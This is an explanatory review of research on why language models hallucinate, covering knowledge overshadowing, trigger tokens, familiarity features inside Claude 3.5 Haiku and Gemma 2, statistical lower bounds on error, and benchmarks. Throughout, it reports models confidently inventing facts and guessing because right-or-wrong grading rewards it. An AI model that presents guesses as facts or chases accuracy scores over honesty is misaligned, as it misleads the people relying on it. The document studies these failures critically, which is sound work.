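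The researchers tested eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models without web search, and also asked about the decisive facts separately. When the models saw only the scientists' names as options, error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%. In many of these errors, the model's answer contradicted facts it had given correctly in response to the separate questions. However, these prompts name both candidates, so the task differs from recalling a birthplace.

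Hu and colleagues explain the errors by how often each association appears in the training data. In simplified form, their result is:

*P*(wrong answer) / *P*(right answer) ≳ (frequency of the misleading association / frequency of the correct one) × *c*

The factor *c* compares how strongly each association leads to its own answer, and the derivation assumes that *c* is at least 1. If the misleading association is 20 times as frequent, the wrong answer is therefore at least about 20 times as probable. But the derivation also assumes that the prompt does not change which candidate is more plausible, which is close to assuming that the model ignores the decisive fact. So the formula describes what happens when a model ignores a fact, but does not explain why the model ignores it.

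### Common statements that overshadow rare ones

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied errors in which a model satisfies one part of a request and neglects another, in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. When they asked Olmo-7B for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. They counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the model's training data and none of female ones. The zero probably reflects a narrow search phrase, since Olmo also named Fei-Fei Li, a woman. Controlled training gives better evidence about frequency, because the researchers decide how often each statement appears.

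Researchers call this effect knowledge overshadowing. For example, suppose a model's training data contains "Happy New Year" 100 times for every "Happy Groundhog Day". Both phrases begin with "Happy", and only the next word shows which ending is right. If the model gives that word too little weight, it completes "Happy Groundhog" with "Year", combining parts of two correct phrases into a wrong one.

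To measure this, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned several models on invented facts, with between 10 and 100 common examples for each rare one. They calculated a relative hallucination rate:

*R* = share of rare prompts that get the common answer / share of common prompts answered correctly

If a model wrote "Year" after 45% of the "Groundhog" prompts and after 90% of the "New" prompts, *R* would be 50%. The rate rose with the imbalance in every task they tried, including these two:

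| Model and question | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, when an event happened | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, where an event happened | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Pythia-410M, when an event happened | 16.5% | 19.4% | 21.6% | 26.3% |
| Pythia-410M, where an event happened | 30.4% | 33.6% | 42.6% | 60.0% |

Many of the same researchers went on to propose a numerical law. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens, so that they could control every statement the models saw. They varied three quantities:

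- *P*, the number of common statements for each rare one.
- *L*, the length of the prompt divided by the length of the part that should change the answer. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", they count seven tokens, of which only "singer" is distinctive, so *L* is 7. One model completed this prompt with "Kim Jong Un".
- *S*, the size of the model.

When they changed one quantity and held the others fixed, the rate rose in a straight line with its logarithm:

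*R*(*P*) = α log(*P*/*P*c), *R*(*L*) = β log(*L*/*L*c), *R*(*S*) = γ log(*S*/*S*c)

The Greek letters and the values marked c are constants fitted to the data. Under this law, going from 10:1 to 100:1 raises the rate by as much as going from 1,000:1 to 10,000:1 would. The law can't hold for all ratios, because the rate can't rise without limit, but it can be accurate over the tested range.

The earlier results for Llama-2-7B allow a rough check. For questions about where an event happened, a logarithmic line drawn through the first and last values predicts 60.4% at 25:1 and 67.4% at 50:1, close to the measured 59.4% and 67.8%. For questions about when it happened, the line predicts 55.6% and 63.0%, above the measured 50.4% and 58.8%.

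Zhang and colleagues also used the law fitted to random tokens to predict error rates in models fine-tuned on ordinary language. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the true rate, equivalent to predicting 54% when the true rate is 50%. That is impressive for such artificial training data. Using the law still requires knowing how often each statement occurs, which the researchers could not measure for large collections of real text.

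The claim that larger models do worse has weaker support. In the 2024 experiments on random tokens, the average rate was 77.3% for the smallest Pythia model, with 160 million weights, and 82.1% for the largest, with 2.8 billion. At 100:1, however, the smallest model had the higher rate, 95.8% to 92.7%. No model in either paper had more than 13 billion weights, so the results are weak evidence about today's largest models.

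Overshadowing could account for the Obama example if "Barack Obama" and "the city of" call up Chicago and the model gives too little weight to "was born in". The right fact may still be available in such cases. To bring it out, Zhang and colleagues developed a decoding method called CoDA, which finds the neglected words by masking parts of the prompt and then favors answers that depend on them. For each candidate answer *y*, it calculates:

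score(*y*) = log *P*(*y*, full prompt) − log *P*(*y*, prompt with the neglected words masked)

They give the example of a Qwen model that named Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian, as a famous African researcher in machine learning. Suppose masking "African" raises Bengio's probability from 40% to 50% but lowers an African researcher's from 5% to 1%. The score is then higher for the African researcher, whose probability depends on the masked word.

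On the researchers' own test of overshadowing, CoDA raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 20.8% to 46.8% on random-token statements and from 41.4% to 65.0% on questions about time. CoDA adds no outside information, so the model must already have had some trace of the right answer in the cases it corrected. More than half of the random-token answers were still wrong.

### Words that trigger a wrong answer

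Overshadowing experiments start from a known imbalance, whereas *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* describes a way to work backwards from a false answer to the words in the prompt that triggered it, which need not be next to each other. In the main example, the prompt describes a successful singer who was born in New York and never watched *The Lion King*, and the model has to complete a name that begins with "El". The intended answer is Elvis Crespo, but the model tends towards Elton John, an Englishman who wrote songs for the film. Adding the sentence about *The Lion King* makes his name more likely, even though the sentence is no evidence for it.

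The paper measures the association between some words *s* in the prompt and an output *o* as:

Ψ(*o*, *s*) = log [*P*(*o* appears, given that *s* is in the prompt) / *P*(*o* appears)]

Suppose "Elton John" appears in 1% of all outputs but in 8% of those where the prompt mentions *The Lion King*. The association between the two is then log 8. When associations are independent, their values add, so their effects on the probability multiply. A second group of words that makes the name five times as likely would then raise its probability from 8% to 40%. Real words are rarely independent, so this is only an approximation.

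A model gives a false answer when that answer's associations outweigh those of the right answer. If they are much stronger, the model gives the false answer with confidence. If neither answer has a strong association, the output is a matter of chance, much as in an unassociated hallucination. This suggests that the two kinds of error Cheang and colleagues separate with a single threshold lie on a continuum.

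To find the trigger, the researchers made 512 altered copies of a prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones, and searched for the group of original tokens that best predicted the false answer. To test the result, they kept those tokens, filled the rest of the prompt with either random tokens or text written by another model, and counted how often the same false answer returned.

Each method chose half of the prompt's tokens to keep, and the rest were replaced. With the new method's choices, the false answer returned in 46.5% of trials for a Llama model with 70 billion weights, compared with 19.8% for the best rival method. For Olmo-7B, the figures were 42.5% and 27.5%. The rival methods were at a disadvantage because they rate individual tokens in one particular prompt, while the new method searches directly for groups of tokens that trigger the false answer across many prompts.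 Even so, a false answer that returns after half the prompt is replaced must depend heavily on the part that remains.

In one case, the researchers gave GPT-4o the web address of a paper and asked for a summary. GPT-4o instead described a much better-known paper, "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization". The trigger was mainly pieces of the address, including the digits for the paper's year and month. When the researchers put a similar address after a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon, GPT-4o named the Adam paper again. It had apparently learned to associate that paper with addresses from around the same date, but neither the prompt nor this association supports the claim that the address leads to the Adam paper.

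For Olmo-7B, the researchers also searched the training data. How often documents containing the trigger also contained the false answer correlated at 0.72 with how often the trigger reproduced that answer in the model. This is good evidence that such errors reflect patterns in the training text, although, as with OLMoTrace's matches, the documents need not state the false claim.

### Does one confirmed fact make a model more confidently wrong?

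If a few words can trigger a false answer, part of the evidence for a question might do the same. Lathkar (2026) claims in *Anchored Confabulation* that a model makes confident errors more often when it is given one confirmed fact towards an answer that takes several steps, and that further facts remove these errors. For example, a question might ask where the wife of a certain film's director was born. A model told only who the director was might fill in the wife and her birthplace with more confidence than if it had been told nothing.

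Lathkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 160 three-step questions, adding between zero and three confirmed facts to the retrieved passages. The main result is an AUROC-like score for how well a confident style, meaning few hedging phrases and many names, predicts that a question belongs to a "needs better retrieval" group. A score above 0.5 means that the model sounds more confident on questions in this group than on the others.

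| Confirmed facts in the prompt | Score with the main confidence measure | Score with a second confidence measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.613 | 0.616 |
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.589 |
| 2 | 0.595 | 0.492 |
| 3 | 0.536 | 0.551 |

The claim rests on the rise from 0.613 to 0.656, which is weak evidence because the score does not measure how often the model is confidently wrong. Lathkar put a question in the "needs better retrieval" group if a more elaborate search system had given a better answer than the model did without added facts. Questions kept their labels even if an added fact led the model to the right answer, so the score could rise without any additional wrong answers.

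Lathkar also tested each score only against 0.5 and did not test whether 0.656 was reliably higher than 0.613. With 99 questions in one group and 61 in the other, the standard error of one score is roughly 0.04, about the size of the rise. Comparing the same questions before and after would reduce this uncertainty somewhat. But when Lathkar applied a broader confidence measure to the same answers, the score fell after the first fact.

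Attempts to extend the result mostly failed. On 200 new three-step questions, the score without added facts was 0.531, not reliably different from chance. Lathkar attributes this to shorter reference answers, which made the labels less accurate. A proposed law predicts a smaller rise for four-step questions, but the score fell from 0.672 to 0.649. The prediction for six-step questions is untested. In an experiment with GPT-4o, which retrieved its own evidence step by step, the score fell after the first step instead of rising.

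It is still plausible that partial evidence sometimes leads a model to invent the rest, but this study doesn't establish that. A direct test would be to regrade every answer after each added fact and count the confident wrong ones.

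## Why does a model answer when it could say it does not know?

An association between Obama and Chicago can explain why a model names Chicago as his birthplace, but not why it names a city when it could decline to answer. Developers train most chat models to decline at least some questions. To find out why this training fails, researchers have studied signals inside the models that respond to familiar names, and the way developers train and grade the models.

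### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a stand-in for the model's MLPs out of 30 million "features", artificial units that each tend to be active for one recognizable idea, such as Texas or the names of sports. For a given prompt, they traced which features strengthened or weakened others on the way to the answer. This tracing describes only the stand-in, so they changed the same features in the real model to see whether its answer changed as expected.

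Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Haiku continues with "Pickleball". It has no useful information about a Michael Batkin, but sentences like this usually continue with a sport. When a user asks in a chat which sport he plays, Haiku responds with an apology and a statement that it can't find a record of him.

Two groups of features push that reply in opposite directions. Features related to sports push the model to name a sport, while "can't answer" features push it to begin with "I apologize". The "can't answer" features get much of their activity from features that are active in almost any chat, so Lindsey and colleagues infer that the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names push it further toward declining.

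If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

To test this account, the researchers turned the "known answer" and "known entity" features up or down in four prompts.

| Question | Usual reply | Change to the "known" features | Reply after the change |
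|---|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Declines | Turned up | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | "Basketball" | Turned down | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Name a paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Turned up | Invents an answer |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper he didn't write | Turned down a lot | Declines |

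The Karpathy case is the most informative because the model invented an answer without interference. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in deep learning, the field Karpathy is known for. Some of the "known" features were active, though less than for Jordan, and they weakened the refusal. Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, is less well known, and his name did not activate them. The features apparently respond to whether the model recognizes the name, and a model can recognize a researcher without being able to recall anything they wrote.

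Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes they published cover only a small part of what the model computes. The changes they made to features had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Turning up the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt was not enough to make the model decline, which is surprising if those features help to cause refusals. The experiments show that the "known" features can push Haiku toward answering or declining in these prompts, but not what share of its invented answers start with a recognized name.

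### Known and unknown names in Gemma 2

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found a similar signal in Google's open Gemma 2 models, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state *x* as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Each *d* is a direction in the dictionary, each *a* is the strength of that direction in this hidden state, and *b* is a constant. Training rewards the network for reconstructing *x* accurately and penalizes it for every *a* that isn't zero, so most strengths are zero for any one token. The directions with nonzero strengths are often easy to interpret. Researchers steer a model by adding a multiple of one direction to the hidden state while the model runs.

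Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They scored each direction by how much more often it was active for one group than for the other. A direction active for 90% of unknown names and 10% of known ones would score 0.8. In Gemma 2 2B, the best directions were in the middle layers and worked for all four types of entity. One was active for "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men", and another was active for "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

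Steering along these directions changed how often the chat version of the model declined. The researchers used 100 questions about unknown entities:

- Adding the "unknown" direction made the model decline almost every time.
- Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer.
- Adding the "known" direction made refusals only slightly rarer. In one example, it led the model to say that Wilson Brown, an invented player, was born on August 1, 1994.

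The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma 2 2B, the "unknown" direction had the stronger effect, whereas in Haiku the "known" features could produce an invented answer but the "unknown name" features could not make the model refuse a question about Jordan. The two experiments used different tools and strengths, so this contrast may not mean much, but it is a reason not to assume that every model uses the same mechanism. The vector added to Gemma's hidden state was also large, about twice the length of the hidden state.

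The directions affected recall as well as refusal. When Ferrando and colleagues added the "unknown" direction at an entity's name, the attention heads that carry facts to the end of the prompt took less information from that name, even when the model knew the entity.

The dictionaries came from Gemma's base version, before chat training, yet the directions also steered the chat version. This suggests that the model learned to separate familiar from unfamiliar names during its original training, and that chat training later connected this ability to refusals. *Where Confabulation Lives* (Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, 2025) looks for internal features behind the same behavior, using a dataset built to isolate invented facts about unknown entities across several types of prompt. The variety of prompts matters because most of the evidence from Haiku and Gemma comes from short questions about a single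 name.

### Do other models decline by default?

Some small models appear to answer by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode switched off. Some questions were about famous and obscure events from before the end of the model's training data, and others were about later events.

| Questions about | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
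|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier events | 140 | 156 | 0 |
| Later events | 95 | 246 | 147 |

The model never declined any of the questions about earlier events, even though it got more than half of them wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong winner of the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. Nearly all the questions about later events mention a year, and Kazei concludes that the date, rather than uncertainty about the answer, triggered the refusals. Even when a question included a recent date, the model answered wrongly more often than it declined.

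Kazei also found a direction in Qwen's last layer that made replies open like a refusal, usually with a phrase beginning "As". Only about a third of these replies went on to decline, and the rest gave an answer. Forcing the opening words without changing the hidden state produced the same proportion of refusals, so the direction seems to control how a reply starts. Pushing the hidden state in the opposite direction turned most refusals into invented answers but left correct answers intact. In Gemma 2 2B, a very strong push turned 87% of the forced openings into full refusals, compared with 30–40% for a weaker one.

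No single feature in Qwen represented inventing an answer. Kazei suggests that the ordinary answering process produces an invented answer when the fact is missing. This is close to the opposite of the account of Haiku, in which the model declines to answer unless something stops it.

Both accounts could be right, because developers train their models differently. Kazei points out that Meta's report on Llama 3 describes a training stage that generated refusals for questions the model had answered confidently but wrongly, and that the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing equivalent. Google did give Gemma 2 some refusal training, according to a passage that Ferrando and colleagues quote. But a model may learn less about when to decline if the refusals are not matched to its own errors.

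A model can also recognize familiar names without using that familiarity to decide whether to answer. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) examines four Polish models with between 1.5 billion and 11 billion weights. Before the answer began, their internal activity indicated how familiar an athlete, city or writer was. This signal was related to how reliable the answers were, but the models did not use it to decide when to refuse.

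Steering experiments also need to check whether the answers are correct. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (2026), changing one feature did not make refusals match a model's knowledge better. Switching off 200 features had a clear effect, but by another language model's grading, wrong answers about known entities rose from 62% to 77% and correct answers fell from 8% to 0%. Anyone who had counted only refusals could have mistaken this for better judgment about when to answer. Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals by searching for common phrases, so their main result has a similar limit, although their examples include invented answers.

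### Facts that appear once in training

A recognition signal can explain why a model answers a particular question, but not why models tend to guess. Kalai and Vempala gave a statistical reason in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), where they proved that a calibrated model must invent certain kinds of fact at some minimum rate, regardless of its architecture or the quality of its training data. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often statements are true, so about 30% of the statements it rates at 30% are true.

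The proof uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a model's training text mentions 1,000 birthdays, and 200 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. Turing's method uses this share to estimate that about 20% of further birthday mentions would be about someone new. The model has no information about a new person's birthday, so a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If it still gives a date as often as its training text does, about 20% of its answers will be wrong.

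The errors in this example are mainly about people the model never saw. The number of people it saw once is useful only for estimating how many it never saw.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the proof to models that receive questions and can reply "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

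- *s* is the singleton rate, the number of questions answered exactly once in training divided by the number of training examples.
- *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays.
- *N* is the number of training examples.
- *δ* measures miscalibration. It compares the model with the training text on the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/*m*, and is the difference between the total probabilities that the two assign to those answers.

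If *s* is 20% and there are a billion training examples, the second and third terms are each about half a percentage point, so the minimum error rate is about 18.9%, less *δ*. With only a million examples, the third term grows to almost 12 points and the minimum falls to 7.7%, less *δ*. The simplified claim that at least 20% of answers will be wrong if 20% of birthdays are seen once therefore depends on a lot of data and good calibration.

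The result also depends on the facts being arbitrary, meaning that nothing else the model has learned helps predict them. This is nearly true of birthdays but not of birthplaces, since a model can often guess a country from a name. The proof further assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as those in the training text, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model would generally make more errors if the last two assumptions were relaxed.

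Calibration is the assumption that matters most for refusals. Suppose the training text answers 90% of questions and says "I don't know" to the other 10%. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it puts all its probability on a response that the training text gives only 10% of the time. Its *δ* is therefore 0.9, and the formula no longer implies any errors. So the proof does not show that every model must invent facts. Kalai and colleagues make this point with the example of a system that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise says "I don't know". Standard pretraining pushes models towards calibration, but later training can move them away from it.

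### How well does the theory match real models?

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, used models simple enough to control to test how the share of facts seen only once in training relates to the share of false output. They trained a bigram model, which chooses each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 lists of film facts, each with an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They then used the model to generate 10,000 lists. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated lists that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

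When all the facts appeared once, perfect calibration would have required nearly every list to be false, so a rate of 50% fits the theory only if the models were badly calibrated. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose along with the share of facts seen once. The experiment supports the direction of the relationship, but it can't be used to calculate a real model's error rate.

They then made models miscalibrated on purpose by repeating some of the training examples. The models assigned too much probability to facts they had seen, which left less for invented ones. Repeating as little as 5% of the examples cut false statements by up to 40% while keeping accuracy about the same. They tested this in bigram models and in language models fine-tuned on biographies, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight setups.

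The theory explains other errors less well. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of their work published in *Nature*, acknowledges that models often invent references to books and articles. Authors, libraries and other writers tend to mention a publication many times, so few publications should appear only once in the training data. This doesn't contradict the proof, which gives only a minimum error rate, but something else must cause many of these errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

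They cover such cases with a more general result that relates writing true statements to recognizing them. Researchers can use any model as a classifier by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Apart from small corrections and miscalibration, the model's error rate when writing is at least twice its error rate as a classifier. If it cannot tell true birthdays from false ones, it misclassifies about half of a set with equal numbers of each, and nearly everything it writes about those birthdays will be false.

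A model can be a poor classifier even when it has the data it needs. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered either 2 or 3. The information was in the prompt, but models process text as tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word and found the single D. A model can also answer wrongly because it fails to recall a stored fact, as in the tests by Calderon and colleagues.

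### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

Pretraining accounts for a base model's guesses, but developers then spend a lot of effort on making chat models more reliable. Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing survives partly because of how the field grades models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If *p* is the chance that a model's answer is right, its expected score is:

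*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

Declining scores 0, so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right is worth making. To change this, a test can subtract points for errors. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t* and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives it as 2, which is a mistake; the *Nature* version has 3.)

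| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, 3-point penalty | Better choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 | Decline |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 | Decline |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | No difference |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |

The ranking of two OpenAI models depends on how wrong answers are scored. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks first, although it made more than three times as many errors. If a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 3 and declining scored 0, GPT-5-mini would rank first, with an average of about −0.46 against −2.10 for o4-mini.

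When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that errors carried no penalty and that it should always make its best guess, it declined to answer only 1.5% of the questions. Its accuracy rose to 21.8% and its error rate to 76.7%. If its earlier answers stayed much the same, only about 9% of the additional guesses were right. Those guesses still improved its score under right-or-wrong scoring.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fairly good answer that contains invented facts.

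This kind of scoring can also discourage developers from reducing errors. In one experiment, a model answered each question twice and declined if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but it also cut correct answers from 71% to 61%. The check therefore made the model worse by accuracy alone, but raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52 when errors carried a 1-point penalty. It also lowered accuracy and raised the score with the penalty for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

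### Is grading really the cause?

These results show that accuracy scores favor guessing, but not how much the scores influence developers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The argument is that developers choose training methods and models partly by their scores, and so end up with models that guess. This is plausible, but none of the experiments measures those choices. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI released it even though it declined to answer most SimpleQA questions and had a lower accuracy score than o4-mini.

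Telling a model how its errors will be scored is not enough either. Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in the prompt and tested the four models with penalties of up to 9 points. The models declined more often as the penalty rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by declining every question. To follow the incentive, a model needs an accurate estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, and these models were overconfident. Putting the penalty into the training reward is a separate approach that might also improve those estimates.

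### How the two accounts fit together

The internal and statistical accounts describe different stages of the same process. Pretraining makes a model continue a sentence about Michael Batkin with a plausible sport, and it also teaches the model to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Chat training can then teach the model to decline when a name is unfamiliar. Developers' choices, including how they score guesses, may affect how readily the model answers. This is an inference, because the studies of internal features did not compare copies of a model trained under different scoring rules.

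Together, the accounts also help explain why models still invent references. The singleton argument is mainly about people and facts that a model has never seen. A switch that responds to unfamiliar names should prevent many of those errors, as it does for Batkin in Haiku. It is less useful when the name is familiar but the model can't recall the fact, as with Karpathy's papers. This fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that associated hallucinations are more common for well-known people.

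Whether a model should decline also depends on how sure it is of the specific fact, not just on whether it recognizes the name. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the model should name a paper by Karpathy only if it is more than 75% sure that he wrote it. Recognizing his name is weak evidence that he wrote a particular paper, so a model that relies on this will guess too often about people whose names it recognizes, even if its developers penalize errors.

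## How often do these answers occur?

Nobody has measured a general rate for untraced answers, because researchers define the category differently and divide by different totals. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, 2021) and Jeripity Venkata (*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, 2026) planted a different answer in the prompt and counted responses that matched neither that answer nor the original or correct one. Jung and Gonen (*PHANTOMBENCH*, 2026) asked about things that don't exist and counted every reply that didn't decline to answer. Pham and Tran (*Don't Pick a Winner*, 2026) asked questions without supporting text and counted the wrong answers.

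| Study | Model | Task | Rate | Share of what | What the label includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | T5 | Answer from a passage that uses another name for the right answer | At least 15% | Questions answered correctly before the change | Any answer that matches neither name exactly |
| Longpre and colleagues | RoBERTa | Copy an answer from a news passage with a false answer planted in it | 27% | Questions answered correctly before the change | Any other words from the passage |
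| Jeripity Venkata | Eight model setups | Answer an obscure question after reading a false answer | 22–51% | All responses to these questions | Hedges, multiple answers, invented answers and unreadable responses |
| Jung and Gonen | Six open models with 7–12 billion weights | Answer questions about invented terms and names | 7–73% | All replies | Anything except declining |
| Jung and Gonen | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Explain an invented term | 35% | All replies | Anything except declining |
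| Pham and Tran | Qwen3.5-35B | Answer questions with no supporting text | 45% | All questions | Any wrong answer, whatever its cause |

All of these figures can include responses that came from the prompt or stored knowledge. Most also leave out correct guesses. PhantomBench avoids the second problem because no guess about a nonexistent thing can be correct.

### Answers that match neither side of a conflict

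Longpre and colleagues trained T5, an early Google language model, to answer questions from a single passage. They then changed the passage and tested T5 only on the questions it had answered correctly before the change.

The mildest change replaced the answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". This introduced nothing false, but at least 15% of the answers matched neither name. The researchers read 40 of these answers. Sixteen were versions of the original name that failed an exact match, and eleven were unrelated words from the passage. Only six were hallucinations, which the researchers defined as answers that did not appear in the passage. If the sample is typical, an unmatched rate of 15% would mean invented answers to about 2% of the questions.

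The mix was different when the planted answer was false. In one case, the passage gave the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" as "Chile" instead of "The Crazy Chicken", and T5 answered "the oiled bird". Hallucinations made up 19 of 40 unmatched answers when the planted answer was of the right type, such as one person's name in place of another's, and 26 of 40 when it was of the wrong type, such as an organization in place of a person.

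Longpre and colleagues' main measure, the memorization ratio, ignores unmatched answers:

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + planted answers)

If a model gives the original answer to 20 questions, the planted answer to 50 and something else to 30, the ratio is 20/70, or 29%. It would still be 29% if the test had left out the 30 questions that got other answers.

Jeripity Venkata tested newer models on questions from PopQA, a set based on Wikidata. Each conversation began with the question and an answer the model had given in an earlier study. The user then cited a source for a false answer and asked the model to reason step by step. On the 100 questions about the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia, the share of responses that matched neither the false answer nor the correct one was 22% for Llama 4 Maverick, 31% for GPT-4o, 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 51% for Gemini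 2.5 Flash.

It is unclear how many of these responses were inventions. One table in the paper counts all of them as "appropriate uncertainty", but an appendix attributes Gemini's high rate to a tendency to invent a third answer, such as "Venice" for someone's birthplace. The models' average confidence in these responses was 3.70 out of 5, between the averages for accepting the false answer (2.98) and giving the correct one (4.42). Jeripity Venkata interprets this as a sign of genuine hedging, but a mixture of cautious hedges and confident inventions could produce the same average.

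Pham and Tran counted refusals separately, and their results suggest that refusals can make up most of the answers that seem to come from neither source. They gave Llama-3.1-8B false information on 267 questions that it could answer correctly on its own. It answered 12% correctly and 20% incorrectly, and declined to answer the other 68%. A decoding method that makes the model rely more on the prompt raised the share of wrong answers to 70%, mostly by replacing refusals. The rate measured for a model therefore also depends on the decoding method.

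The labels also differ because Jeripity Venkata counts a response as resisting the false source only if it is correct. If a model first answers, wrongly, that someone was born in Venice and repeats this when given the false source, the response goes into the "neither" group. Tighidet and colleagues would have labeled it parametric, because it matches the model's original answer.

Instructions also change the rate. When Jeripity Venkata told the same models to answer only from the document, they gave the document's answer 95–99% of the time and never the correct one. The other 1–5% of responses gave neither answer.

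### Formats that leave no room for a third answer

Some test formats prevent a model from writing an invented answer. Longpre and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, which answers by selecting words from the passage. After the passage was changed, RoBERTa almost never gave the original answer, but at least 15% of its answers still failed to match the planted one. Of 40 such answers, 26 were unrelated words from the passage. In one error of this kind, a model asked for the number of farmers in the United States gave the number of agricultural workers. That number was in the prompt, but nothing there identified it as the number of farmers.

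Multiple-choice tests can misclassify guesses. Suppose a test offers only two birthplaces for Brenda Johnston, one from the prompt and one from a reference database. A model with no stored information about Johnston still has to choose, and the test records its answer as reliance on either the prompt or memory, even if the choice was random.

Adding more options only partly solves this. With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, and the test counts it as knowledge. If the model picks one of the two extra options, the test can count the answer as "neither", but the model did not invent it, and could answer "Portland" only if the researchers had listed it. A low "neither" rate on a multiple-choice test is therefore no evidence that a model would rarely invent answers to open questions.

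### Questions about things that do not exist

Questions about invented things avoid most of the difficulty of testing what a model has stored. PhantomBench has 62,411 invented concepts, of which 36,901 are technical terms and the rest are names of events, places and creative works. Jung and Gonen built them in three steps:

1. To make a term, they replaced half the words in a real one. The replacements were either real words from other terms or blends, such as "entermolecule" from "enteric" and "macromolecule". This turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry".
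2. To make a name, they joined a common pattern to a rarer phrase, as in "Battle for Wagner".
3. They searched for each result in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text, and discarded it if they found an exact match.

They asked models whether each concept existed, what it meant, when it began and where it was found or took place. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply declined to answer. On a sample of 120 replies, it agreed with human judges at least as well as the judges agreed with one another.

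On the full benchmark, the six open models wrongly accepted 16.2% of the concepts as real when asked directly. When asked what a concept meant, they gave an answer 33.4% of the time. Overall rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

Jung and Gonen tested other models on smaller samples. The table shows how often some of them answered questions about invented names.

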